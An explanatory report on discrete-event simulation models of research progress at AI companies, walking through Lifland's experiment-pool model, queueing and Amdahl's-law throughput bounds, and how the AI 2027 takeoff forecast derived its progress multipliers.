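# Discrete-event models of research progress accelerated by AI

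## What is a discrete-event model of research progress?

A discrete-event model is a computer simulation whose state changes only at separate moments, called events, and whose clock jumps from one event to the next. Engineers use such models to study how long things wait, and what they wait for, in call centres, hospitals and factories. A discrete-event model of research progress simulates a research organisation, usually an AI company. It tracks individual experiments as a team designs them, runs them on computers and analyses the results. Each useful result speeds up later research in the model. The main example is a model that Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, coded in early 2024.

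These models are used to estimate how much faster research as a whole goes when AI speeds up parts of it. The two speedups can differ greatly. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI system that does any coding task in AI research at 30 times the speed of the best human engineer and runs in a great many copies. They estimate that it would speed up coding about 100-fold but research overall only about 5-fold, though they stress that both figures are guesses. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, argue about the results and decide what to try next, and faster coding does little to speed up any of that.

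AI companies see the same gap in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's researchers contribute code faster and each run more experiments than before, but that the overall pace probably won't keep up with those measures, because a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a related bottleneck that benchmark scores leave out: the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

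Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on overall progress doubling in a way plausibly due to AI, which a large speedup in coding alone would not show. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the overall speedup directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR, and perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. The range is wide even though METR had deep access to the company. There is also no direct evidence on how far slow processes limit progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence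 explosion?* (2026). A simulation cannot supply that evidence, but it can work out what would follow if the slow processes took a given amount of time.

### How the clock moves

*The Basics of Simulation* (White and Ingalls, 2016) defines most of the vocabulary, which comes from operations research. The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system at a given time. An *event* is an instant when the state changes. The *clock* holds the current simulated time, and the *calendar* lists scheduled events, earliest first. A *queue* is a line of things waiting for something with limited capacity, such as a member of staff. A *random draw* is a number the program picks from a chosen distribution when a duration or outcome isn't fixed in advance. The program takes the earliest event off the calendar, moves the clock to that time, changes the state, adds any resulting events to the calendar,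 and repeats.

White and Ingalls use the phone line of an electronics retailer as an example. Callers go through a voice menu and then wait for sales staff. One salesperson handles car stereos, and two handle everything else. At noon, seven callers are on hold. The calendar shows a new call due at 12:01:40 and another caller due to leave the menu at 12:02:40.

So the program skips a hundred seconds in which nothing happens and sets the clock to 12:01:40, when the new call arrives. The line turns callers away only when more than ten are on hold, so this one reaches the menu. A random draw gives it a minute and a half there, and the program puts its exit on the calendar for 12:03:10. It also schedules the next arrival for 12:03:00. Then the clock jumps to 12:02:40, when another caller leaves the menu. This caller wants a car stereo, but the one person who sells them is busy and two others are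 already in line, so the caller joins the queue in third place. The calendar has no entry for the end of this caller's wait, because the wait depends on how long the calls ahead last.

To make each random draw, the program generates a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and converts it to the distribution it needs. If a delay is equally likely to take any value from 10 to 20 minutes, a draw of 0.7312 becomes 17.3 minutes. Research work probably needs a more lopsided distribution, since some experiments take far longer than the typical one. Lifland's working note, *Pseudocode for the model*, uses lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail.

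Two other kinds of model could address the same question. In a model built on differential equations, quantities change continuously at rates the equations specify, without separate events. An agent-based model gives many individuals their own rules of behaviour. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) contrasts agent-based models, whose state advances with time, with discrete-event models, whose state advances with events. White and Ingalls, who teach simulation, advise solving the equations whenever possible, because a solution covers every case at once. They argue for simulation because complex systems can almost never be solved this way.

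### An experiment as a series of events

Research suits discrete-event modeling. A researcher can give full attention to only one piece of work at a time, just as a sales agent can take only one call. Several computer runs can go on at once, however, and the people who launched them are free to do something else. Results also arrive at separate moments. A team may know nothing on Monday about whether an idea works and have the answer on Tuesday, and the answer can affect what anyone does only once it arrives.

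Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a month at an AI company in which most of the computing power goes into one big training run and many teams share the rest. Each team does about one small run a week, with even smaller test runs in between. While one team writes code or studies its results, the processors run another team's experiments.

The example that serves from here on is much simpler. A team spends 3 weeks designing and coding an experiment, the run takes 2 weeks, and analysis takes 1 week. At most three of the team's experiments may run at once. These numbers are illustrative and come from no source. Suppose also that the team always finishes the task in hand before it takes up another, and that it analyses a waiting result before it designs anything new. The first eleven weeks then go like this:

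| Week | Event | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Designs and codes experiment A |
| 3 | A is ready and its run begins | Designs and codes B |
| 5 | A's run ends | Carries on with B; A's result waits |
| 6 | B is ready and its run begins | Analyses A |
| 7 | Analysis of A ends | Designs and codes C |
| 8 | B's run ends | Carries on with C; B's result waits |
| 10 | C is ready and its run begins | Analyses B |
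| 11 | Analysis of B ends | Designs and codes D |

The program updates at only eight moments in eleven weeks and skips the time between them. From week 7 the pattern repeats every four weeks. Experiment B takes eight weeks from start to finish, including two in which its result waits for someone to be free to look at it. The team never reaches the limit of three experiments running at once, because it prepares them too slowly for even two to overlap.

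Real teams are messier than a simple model because people interrupt one task for another, watch runs in progress, and stop a run early if it is clearly failing. A modeller can add events for this behaviour, such as a mid-run check, but each addition needs a rule and usually another number to estimate.

### Measuring the speed of research

The rest of this report uses eight terms repeatedly. The first four describe the team's work, the next two describe the AI systems the team produces, and the last two describe how AI changes the pace of the work.

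| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serial time | Time a team must spend on an experiment itself, one piece of work after another | 3 weeks of design and coding plus 1 week of analysis: 4 weeks |
| Runtime | Clock time an experiment spends running on computers, during which the team can do other work | 2 weeks |
| Running limit | The largest number of experiments one team may have running at once | 3 |
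| Throughput | Experiments completed per week | One every 4 weeks: 0.25 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | How much capability a given amount of computing yields, relative to a starting date | At a value of 2, a training run achieves what took twice the computing at the start |
| Effective compute | Physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency | 3 times the computing at an efficiency of 2: 6 times the effective compute |
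| Task speedup | How many times faster one kind of work goes with AI | Design and coding fall from 3 weeks to 1: a speedup of 3 |
| Progress multiplier | How many times faster algorithmic progress as a whole goes with AI than without it | 1 week with AI achieves what 5 weeks would without it: 5 |

Effective compute can serve as a single scale for how capable an AI system is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use it this way in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when they estimate how much of it a system would need to replace a company's software engineers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead uses the phrase for the research work that a stock of computing supplies when it runs automated researchers, which is an input to research rather than a measure of what research has produced.

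Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. One uses AI as normal to speed up its algorithmic progress, the other is not allowed to, and neither may add much computing power. If the second needs N weeks to get as far as the first gets in one, the multiplier is N. The multiplier therefore covers only algorithmic progress, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic covers all AI progress, including progress from more computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute. If that half continues at its old rate while algorithmic progress goes 5 times faster, overall progress goes only 3 times faster (half of 5 plus half of 1).

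Throughput is not progress either. A team could double the number of experiments it completes and learn nothing from the extra ones.

### Why one run is not enough

The simulation gives the same answer every time if the durations are fixed, as in the table of events, but random draws make the answer vary. Suppose each of the team's experiments has a one-in-ten chance of producing the breakthrough it is looking for (another invented number). The durations stay the same, so result number *k* arrives in week 4*k* + 3. In one simulation out of ten, the first experiment produces the breakthrough, in week 7. The chance of seven failures in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the median simulation succeeds with its seventh result, in week 31. The chance of 22 failures in a row is 0.9²², or about 10%, so about one simulation in ten still has no breakthrough in week 91. The average breakthrough comes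 in week 43.

A single run of this model could give week 7 or week 95. Modellers therefore run it hundreds or thousands of times with new random draws and report the distribution, typically as a median and a range containing a stated share of the outcomes. The average alone would be misleading here because a minority of very long searches pulls it well above the median. Luck tends to matter more when results also speed up later research, because an early success makes all of a team's later work a little faster.

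White and Ingalls show the danger of relying on one run with their simulation of a phone line. In one simulated three-hour period, 7 callers got a busy signal. Over 30 such periods the average was 9.9, and the 95% confidence interval for that average ran from 8.2 to 11.7, so the first run's count was low by chance.

That interval describes how well the modeller knows the average, not how widely the outcomes are spread. Its half-width is roughly 1.96 × *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation across runs and *n* is the number of runs. Four times as many runs will halve the interval, but more runs won't narrow the gap between week 7 and week 91, because that gap comes from the modelled process. The spread matters more for a forecast about one company, because only one of those histories will happen to it. Readers also need to know how many runs produced a result, and the reporting checklist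 in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) includes stating and justifying that number.

To estimate a progress multiplier, a modeller compares runs with AI to runs without it. If the AI runs happen to draw short experiments, AI will look more helpful than it is, so modellers usually give both versions the same random draws. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) does this in a discrete-event simulation of software teams that adopt AI tools. It also simulates a version of each team that never adopts them. The two histories are identical up to the moment of adoption, so any later difference comes from the AI.

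None of this protects against wrong inputs. If the true chance of a breakthrough is one in fifty, a million runs that assume one in ten will give a precise but wrong answer. In his main experiment, Alenezi runs each setting 100 times and reports intervals that, he notes, reflect only simulation noise. He separately varies twelve uncertain assumptions about AI across 600 combinations to see which conclusions hold. This second exercise probably matters much more for models of AI research, because many of their inputs are guesses.

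## How does a model of an AI company's experiments work, step by step?

Lifland coded the model in early 2024, at about the time he was writing the first draft of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at every kind of thinking. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he recalls writing most of that draft, with a little help from Kokotajlo. The scenario came out in April 2025 with several supporting forecasts, including one about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing humans. In an appendix to that forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss the experiment model in three sentences. They thought the approach had some promise but had not found time to explore it in detail.

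The takeoff forecast itself uses a simpler calculation that doesn't model experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, and then divide that time by the progress multiplier. For example, they guess that human researchers would need about 4 years to get from an AI that does all the coding to one that matches the best researchers at the whole job. A progress multiplier of 5 would cut this to about 10 months. But the multiplier climbs towards 25 along the way, and they allow a 15% chance that the first AI to do all the coding can already do the whole job. Their simulation therefore gives a median of 0.3 years, or about 4 months.

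Neither the forecast nor the working note contains any results from the experiment model. In *Pseudocode for the model*, Lifland left the takeaways to be filled in later, and much of the note is scratch work on questions such as how to measure AI performance. The model is therefore useful as a simulation design but doesn't support any forecast.

Lifland told AXRP that the original AI 2027 timelines model mistakenly doubled the speed of software progress if AI made research twice as productive, however much progress there had already been. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. A model with a list of experiments can represent this directly, since good experiments become scarcer as teams complete them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces the group's later model, which represents the same effect with an equation. As Lifland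 describes it, each extra unit of research effort multiplies software efficiency by less than the one before.

### The pool of experiments

Lifland's program creates 10,000 possible experiments at the start and never adds more. Each experiment has five durations and one payoff. The table shows these values for the running example. The equal split of the 3 weeks of design and coding is arbitrary, and the payoff is invented.

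| Property | Symbol in the note | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment design | ED | 1 week |
| Software design | SD | 1 week |
| Programming | SP | 1 week |
| Runtime | RT | 2 weeks |
| Analysis of results | EA | 1 week |
| Efficiency multiplier | AEM | 1.01 |

An efficiency multiplier of 1.01 means the experiment makes the company's algorithms 1% more efficient. The durations are for a team working at the 2023 level, and better AI can shorten them later.

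The program draws these numbers from lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. It can calculate each number as *m* × e^(*σz*), where *m* is the median, *σ* sets the spread and *z* is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. For example, with an invented median runtime of 2 weeks and *σ* of 0.8, half of all runs take less than 2 weeks, but one in ten takes more than 5.6 weeks and one in a hundred takes more than about 13 weeks. The average is about 2.8 weeks.

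All of these draws happen before the simulated research begins. After that, the only randomness is in which handful of experiments each team can choose from. The team expects a gain equal to the experiment's efficiency multiplier, and the company gets exactly that gain once the team has analysed the run. Real experiments often fall short of what their designers expect, so the model probably makes research look more orderly than it is.

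One more number, the monitoring factor, is the same for every experiment. It starts at 1 and falls as AI gets better at watching experiments. The program multiplies each runtime by it, so the time an experiment takes is:

ED + SD + SP + (RT × monitoring factor) + EA

With a factor of 1, the experiment in the running example takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 weeks. If the factor fell to 0.5, the 2-week run would take 1 week and the total would be 5 weeks. The formula leaves out any delay between the end of a run and someone looking at the results.

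Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that better monitoring could shorten runs. Today even medium-sized experiments at AI companies often run overnight with nobody watching. An AI monitoring them could fix some problems almost as soon as they arose, and could stop a run once it was clear whether the idea worked. In the model, monitoring takes none of the team's time, either before or after AI takes it over. Lifland calls this assumption conservative, presumably because real researchers spend time watching their runs, and an AI that took over would free them for other work.

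The simulated company has ten research teams, which Lifland uses to represent a whole company. Each team can do only one piece of work at a time and have at most three experiments running. All ten teams have the same research taste, though Lifland and Kokotajlo had discussed letting it vary. The teams affect one another only by choosing from the same pool and by finding gains that improve the AI they all use.

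### The event loop

A team comes to a decision whenever it finishes a piece of its own work, which means either preparing an experiment or analysing a result. Lifland calls the time between decisions a timestep, but its length isn't fixed. It lasts as long as the work does, which is why the model counts as a discrete-event model. At each decision, the program goes through these steps:

1. If one of the team's runs has ended and its result is still waiting, the team analyses that result. When the analysis ends, the program multiplies the company's algorithmic efficiency by the experiment's efficiency multiplier.
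2. Otherwise, if everything the team has under way is running and fewer than three experiments are running, the team chooses another experiment. It draws a few at random from the pool and takes the one with the highest efficiency multiplier per week of serial time. It then designs and codes this experiment and starts the run.
3. If three experiments are running and none has ended, the team waits.
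4. The program updates effective compute. Physical computing grows with time, so effective compute rises even when the team has found nothing new.
5. The program works out new task speedups from the new level of effective compute. Later design, coding and analysis take less time as a result.
6. The clock jumps to the next decision, and the program starts again from step 1.

Research taste sets how many experiments a team draws at random in step 2. A team with a taste of 5 draws five and does the best one by this measure, while a team with a taste of 1 has to do the only one it draws. The measure ignores runtime, so a team treats a one-week run and a three-month run alike if the experiments otherwise match. Lifland would have preferred to count runtime too, but found that simply adding it to the serial time made things worse.

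The speedups in step 5 come from a schedule that Lifland wrote by hand. For design, programming and analysis separately, it lists how many times faster the work goes at certain levels of effective compute. The program fills in the values between those levels. Runtime has no speedup of its own, so only the monitoring factor can shorten it.

A single result therefore helps all ten teams. If one team makes the algorithms 1% more efficient, effective compute rises by 1%, the company's AI gets slightly better, and every team's next piece of work takes slightly less time. Buying more processors also raises effective compute, and the program treats the resulting improvement in the AI the same way.

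### One team without help from AI

The loop is easiest to follow with the feedback switched off. The table follows one team in the running example, with every task speedup and the monitoring factor held at 1 so that better AI doesn't change the team's pace. Physical computing grows by 2% a week, also an invented number. All three quantities on the right start at 1.

| Week | The team has just finished | What it does next | Physical computing | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
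|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | Prepares A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Preparing A | Prepares B | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 6 | Preparing B | Analyses A | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 7 | Analysing A | Prepares C | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| 10 | Preparing C | Analyses B | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.23 |
| 11 | Analysing B | Prepares D | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.27 |

The rules of the loop produce the order of work shown in the earlier table of events. In week 3, the team has no result to analyse and only one experiment running, so step 2 applies and it starts work on B. A's run ends in week 5, but algorithmic efficiency rises only when the analysis ends in week 7, so the company has the data for two weeks before benefiting from it.

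The team then finishes one experiment every 4 weeks. This equals the serial time per experiment because the team is never idle and never does two things at once.

The running limit would stop this team only if runs lasted more than 6 weeks. With 10-week runs, for example, the team would start A, B and C in weeks 3, 6 and 9. It would then have three experiments running and no result to analyse, so it would sit idle until A's run ended in week 13. Lifland suspected that the limit should rise over time, but in the model it stays at three.

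The table shows only one team's discoveries, so most of its growth in effective compute comes from physical computing. If all ten teams kept to this schedule, they would have finished 20 experiments by week 11, and algorithmic efficiency would be 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22, nearly matching the growth in physical computing over the same period. Effective compute would be about 1.52 instead of 1.27.

With fixed durations, the ten teams would finish at the same time, and the company would make ten discoveries at once every four weeks. Random durations spread the discoveries out. One team might spend three months on a single experiment while another finishes six. The model simulates ten teams partly so that the company's speed doesn't depend on one team's luck.

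### Gaps in the working note

Lifland's note links to the program's code, which may settle some of the points that follow. The description here rests on the note alone.

Several of the gaps are in the notation. Lifland lists a symbol, C, among each experiment's properties but never defines it. It could be the computing power the experiment needs, but none of the note's rules use it. He also lists the monitoring factor there, even though he describes it as the same for every experiment. He uses N for both the 10,000 experiments and the ten teams.

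The rules also leave some questions open. Lifland runs the loop when a team finishes a piece of work, but an idle team has no work to finish. The program must therefore also restart a team when one of its runs ends, or a team that had reached the running limit would stay idle permanently. Step 3 in the list above is the most natural way to fill this gap.

He also doesn't say whether a completed experiment leaves the pool. It presumably does, because the appendix that mentions the model is about experiments getting harder to find, which wouldn't happen if teams could repeat the best ones. At the running example's pace, though, the ten teams complete 130 experiments a year and would need about 77 years to finish all 10,000.

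A modeler must also decide whether an AI improvement partway through a team's task speeds up the rest of that task or only the tasks that follow. The choice matters little when tasks take days and AI improves over months, but it could matter a good deal if AI improved noticeably during a single task.

A bigger problem is that Lifland doesn't list the model's constants, which he set so that the median run looked reasonably accurate in the case without automation. The note gives no medians or spreads for the lognormal distributions, no level of research taste, no growth rate for physical computing and no speedup schedule. Small changes to these can change the results greatly. With 130 experiments a year, algorithms become about 3.6 times as efficient after one year if each experiment improves efficiency by 1%, and more than 500 times as efficient if each improves it by 5%.

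A modeller can't get the right gain directly from studying real experiments, because the model uses ten teams to represent a whole company, so each simulated experiment may represent many real ones.

The results also depend on how the payoffs relate to the durations. If the program draws them independently, an experiment that takes a week is just as likely to bring a large gain as one that takes three months. Teams with good taste could then collect large gains very quickly, which they couldn't do if large gains usually took long projects. Nothing in the note suggests that the draws depend on one another, but nothing rules it out.

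An efficiency multiplier drawn from a lognormal distribution is always above zero but can be below 1, and a multiplier of 0.98 would make the algorithms 2% worse. A real team would discard such a change, but the rules as written would apply it unless the code shifts the distribution so that no multiplier falls below 1.

The model also treats every improvement as permanent and independent of the others, so two experiments that each yield 10% yield 21% together. In his scratch notes, Lifland considers more realistic possibilities. Two improvements might be worth more together than separately, one might partly replace the other, or a new architecture might make an old trick useless. He guesses that a model with these interactions would fit history better, but wonders whether to start with a simpler version without them, which is what the note's rules describe.

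The model's most important omission is probably the shortage of computing power. The ten teams don't draw on a shared pool of processors. Each can run up to three experiments at once, for a company total of 30, and a run takes the same time however many others are under way. If the company doubles its physical computing power, its AI improves, but no team can run a fourth experiment or finish a run sooner.

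Researchers at real AI companies compete for processors. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers at the leading companies would make progress at only 40% of their usual pace if they had a tenth of the computing power. They based this loosely on informal polls, one of which had six respondents, so the figure could easily be wrong. In Lifland's model, however, the same cut would not cancel or delay any runs. It would slow research only by making the company's AI less capable, so in the case without AI assistance it would not slow the experiments at all.

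Without a common stock of processors, the model also misses some of the ways in which AI could help. When Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the effect of an AI that does all the coding, they count four main gains:

- A company could move its processors to whichever team has the most important project, because that team would always have another experiment ready to run. They guess that this would speed research up by 1.5 to 3 times.
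- Teams could redesign their experiments to be smaller, for another 1.2 to 2 times.
- They could waste less computing, by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping runs early, for another 1.2 to 2 times.
- They could run more elaborate experiments that test several things at once, for another 1.1 to 1.5 times.

Lifland's model captures the direct effect of faster coding, which is that a team can start its next run sooner. But of these four further gains, it can represent only part of the third, through the monitoring factor. Teams cannot lend each other processors, and every experiment keeps the payoff and basic runtime that the program drew for it at the start.

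## How much faster does research go when only the researchers' work is sped up?

Suppose AI speeds up only a team's own work. Runs still take as long, each experiment is worth as much as before, and results don't improve the AI. The number of extra experiments the team completes then depends on the serial time *s*, the runtime *r*, the task speedup *a*, and *K*, the largest number of experiments the team can have under way at once. In the running example, *s* is 4 weeks, *r* is 2 weeks and *K* is 3.

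### One experiment at a time

A team that finishes each experiment before starting the next needs *s* + *r* weeks for each one. AI cuts this to *s*/*a* + *r*, so throughput rises by a factor of:

(*s* + *r*) / (*s*/*a* + *r*)

In the running example, an experiment without AI takes 6 weeks, of which 4 are the team's work and 2 are the run. A 30-fold task speedup shortens the work to about a day but leaves the run at 2 weeks, so each experiment takes 2.13 weeks and throughput is 2.8 times as high. Even if AI did the team's work instantly, throughput would be only 6/2 = 3 times as high.

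The formula is a case of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes to work that gets no faster, the whole process can go at most 1/*f* times as fast. Here the run takes a third of the original time, so the limit is 3 times the original speed.

### Several experiments under way

A team that overlaps its experiments faces two limits. Each experiment needs *s* weeks of the team's attention, so the team can't complete more than 1/*s* experiments per week. Each experiment is also under way for at least *s* + *r* weeks. With *K* under way at once, the team can't complete more than *K* in that time. So:

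throughput ≤ the smaller of 1/*s* and *K*/(*s* + *r*)

With AI, *s*/*a* replaces *s* in both places. The textbook chapter *Bounds on Performance* derives the same limit for people who share a computer from separate terminals. Each person thinks for a while, submits a job and waits for the answer. In the research version, the team corresponds to the shared computer, each experiment to a person, and the time an experiment runs to the time a person spends thinking.

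Without AI, the two limits in the running example are 0.25 and 0.5 experiments per week. The lower one applies, and the team is always busy. A 5-fold speedup cuts serial time to 0.8 weeks and raises the limits to 1.25 and 1.07. The second limit now applies, so throughput is about 4.3 times the original rate. A 30-fold speedup raises it to 5.6 times the original rate. As serial time approaches zero, throughput approaches 1.5 experiments per week, which is 6 times the original rate. In general, throughput can rise by at most a factor of *K* × *s*/*r*, where *s* is the serial time without AI.

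Overlapping therefore doubles the ceiling, from 3 to 6. Up to a 4-fold speedup, the team remains the bottleneck, and throughput rises in proportion to the team's speed. Beyond that, the team starts to run out of work. Myers's lecture notes *Bounds on Performance*, which share their title with the textbook chapter, give the number of jobs at which one limit takes over from the other. For a research team, it is (*s* + *r*)/*s*. The example team needs 1.5 experiments under way to stay busy without AI, 3.5 with a 5-fold speedup, and 16 with a 30-fold speedup.

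Here *K* counts the experiments that the team is preparing or analysing as well as those running, as in *Pseudocode for the model*. If the team could prepare a fourth experiment while three were running, one would be ready whenever a run ended, and a 5-fold speedup would multiply throughput by the full 5. So a small scheduling rule can change the result by about a sixth.

### The 5-fold case by hand

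With a 5-fold speedup, preparing an experiment takes 0.6 weeks and analysing it takes 0.2. The run still takes 2 weeks.

| Week | Event | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Prepares A |
| 0.6 | A's run begins | Prepares B |
| 1.2 | B's run begins | Prepares C |
| 1.8 | C's run begins | Waits, with three experiments running |
| 2.6 | A's run ends | Analyses A |
| 2.8 | Analysis of A ends | Prepares D |
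| 3.2 | B's run ends | Carries on with D |
| 3.4 | D's run begins | Analyses B |
| 3.6 | Analysis of B ends | Prepares E |
| 3.8 | C's run ends | Carries on with E |
| 4.2 | E's run begins | Analyses C |
| 4.4 | Analysis of C ends | Prepares F |
| 5.0 | F's run begins | Waits |
| 5.4 | D's run ends | Analyses D |
| 5.6 | Analysis of D ends | Prepares G |

From week 2.8 on, the team completes three experiments every 2.8 weeks, which is exactly the limit. The team works for 2.4 of those weeks and waits for the other 0.4, whereas without AI only the results had to wait.

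### Shorter runs

If AI watches the runs and stops each one as soon as the outcome is clear, the average run might take 1 week instead of 2. This doubles the ceiling on throughput from 6 to 12 times the original rate. The actual gain depends on how fast the team works. With a 30-fold task speedup, throughput rises from 5.6 to 10.6 times the original rate. With a 5-fold speedup, it rises only from 4.3 to 5, because the team becomes the bottleneck again. Without any task speedup, shorter runs don't raise throughput.

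*Bounds on Performance* describes a real case of the same mistake, speeding up something that wasn't the bottleneck. An insurance company was considering new computers for twenty sites and expected the cheaper model to perform 1.5 to 2 times as well as its old machines. The new model's disk needed only 1.9 seconds per job instead of 4.0, but its processor, which was the bottleneck, needed 5.1 seconds instead of 4.6. A busy site would therefore have completed about 10% fewer jobs. Later tests confirmed that the new model did worse at sites with roughly fifteen or more terminals.

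Doubling *K* to 6, which a company might do by buying more processors, would also double the research team's ceiling. But it wouldn't shorten any single experiment, which matters when the next experiment depends on the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that many of the computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More computing lets a company run more experiments at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips can make each one finish faster.

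### Random durations

The calculations so far assume that every experiment takes the same time. If durations vary, several experiments may end together, leaving some results waiting, and at other times the team may have nothing to do. The limits still hold on average, but the team falls short of them.

*Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) describes a standard queueing model for this, in which machines break down at random and a repairer can fix only one at a time. Here, the three experiments are the machines and the team is the repairer. An experiment runs for a random time and then joins the queue for the team, which analyses it, prepares a replacement and starts the new run. The experiment's runtime and the time the team spends on it both follow exponential distributions, so short times are common and long ones occasional. These times vary about as much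 as the runtimes in the earlier lognormal example, where the standard deviation was about 95% of the average.

Let ρ be the average serial time divided by the average runtime, and let *P*₀ be the share of time in which all three experiments are running and the team is idle. In the long run, the queue must grow from one length to the next exactly as often as it shrinks back. With three experiments running, any of them could end next, so the team has one experiment on its hands for a share 3ρ*P*₀ of the time. With two running, the same reasoning gives 2ρ × 3ρ*P*₀ = 6ρ²*P*₀ for two experiments on its hands, and then 6ρ³*P*₀ for three. The shares must add up to 1, so:

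*P*₀ = 1 / (1 + 3ρ + 6ρ² + 6ρ³)

The team completes *a*/*s* experiments per week whenever it is busy, so throughput is (*a*/*s*) × (1 − *P*₀). Without AI, ρ is 2, the team is idle 1% of the time, and throughput is 0.247 experiments per week. With a 5-fold speedup, ρ is 0.4 and the team is idle 28% of the time, twice as much as with fixed durations. Throughput is 0.897 per week, or 3.6 times the rate without AI.

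| Task speedup | Gain, one at a time | Gain, up to three under way | Same, with random durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Randomness slows research the most around a 4-fold speedup, where the team and the runs proceed at about the same pace and either can delay the other. At 30-fold it has little effect, because the team is nearly always waiting for runs. The last two gains in the final column are slightly higher than with fixed durations only because randomness also slows the team a little in the case without AI.

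### How AI 2027 got from 100-fold coding to a multiplier of 5

The calculations above assume that AI speeds up everything the team does. An AI that only codes would help much less. In the running example, software design and programming take 2 of the 4 weeks of serial time. Speeding them up 100-fold leaves 2.02 weeks, because the team would still spend a week designing each experiment and a week analysing it. Throughput therefore only doubles, even with three experiments under way.

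Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless forecast that an AI able to do all the coding would make algorithmic progress 5 times as fast. They expect the gain to come from using the same computing power better. They assume an AI company's processors are rarely idle, so launching more of the same experiments wouldn't help much.

The most fully explained case is the choice of which projects get processors. Suppose a company's most important team has 20% of the computing. Giving it everything today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the processors would sit idle while the team wrote code. If AI wrote the code almost at once, the next experiment could start soon after the last one ended, and the team could go about 5 times as fast with all the computing. It would then make sense for the company to concentrate its computing this way whenever one project mattered most.

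The table adds a fifth range to the four given earlier for the coding AI, and also includes the ranges for an AI that can do the best researchers' whole job. The gains in the last column are in addition to those from the coding AI.

| Source of speedup | AI that does all the coding | AI that does the whole research job |
|---|---|---|
| Moving processors to the most important project | 1.5–3 | 1.5–3 |
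| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 |
| Fewer bugs and earlier stopping | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8–1 | 0.3–1 |
| Better research taste from more thinking | – | 2–8 |
| Better research taste from greater skill | – | 1.5–5 |
| Combined estimate | 5.8 | 417 |

Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the ranges gives a speedup of about 5.8 for the coding AI, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is wider. They settled on 5 after considering reasons to go higher, such as the AI's help in choosing experiments, and reasons to go lower, such as bottlenecks they hadn't noticed.

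Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a 417-fold speedup felt too high for the research AI, and two other methods gave far lower answers. One started with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have only a thirtieth of the computing for each hour of their own time. Based on small informal polls, they guessed that this shortage would cut the gain from 30-fold to about 7-fold. Adjustments for more workers, better workers and less diversity raised it to 26-fold. The other method started from a survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies and gave 24-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted these two methods more and forecast 25-fold. The close agreement surprised them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods include the same 2.5-fold boost for making every researcher as good as the best.

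The five employees had also estimated several separate sources of speedup. Their answers multiplied to about a 14-fold speedup, but when asked directly for the overall speedup, they said about 5-fold. So multiplying factors may well overestimate speedups in general. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that the 417 is a reason to think their figure for the coding AI is also too high.

The throughput limits suggest why multiplying the gains from separate improvements can overestimate their combined effect. In the running example with a 5-fold task speedup, either halving the runtime or doubling *K* raises the total gain from 4.3 to 5. Multiplying the two improvements would give a total gain of nearly 6, but making both changes still gives only 5, because either one alone makes the team the bottleneck again. Smaller experiments, earlier stopping and better use of processors could overlap in the same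 way, since they all relieve a shortage of computing.

### The dispute over Amdahl's law

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers rise from 5 to 25, then 250, and finally 2,000 for an AI that is far better than people at everything. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such multipliers require AI to speed up almost every detail of the work. By Amdahl's law, a 5-fold overall speedup is impossible if more than 20% of the original work stays at its old pace. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05%, or just over a minute of a 40-hour week.

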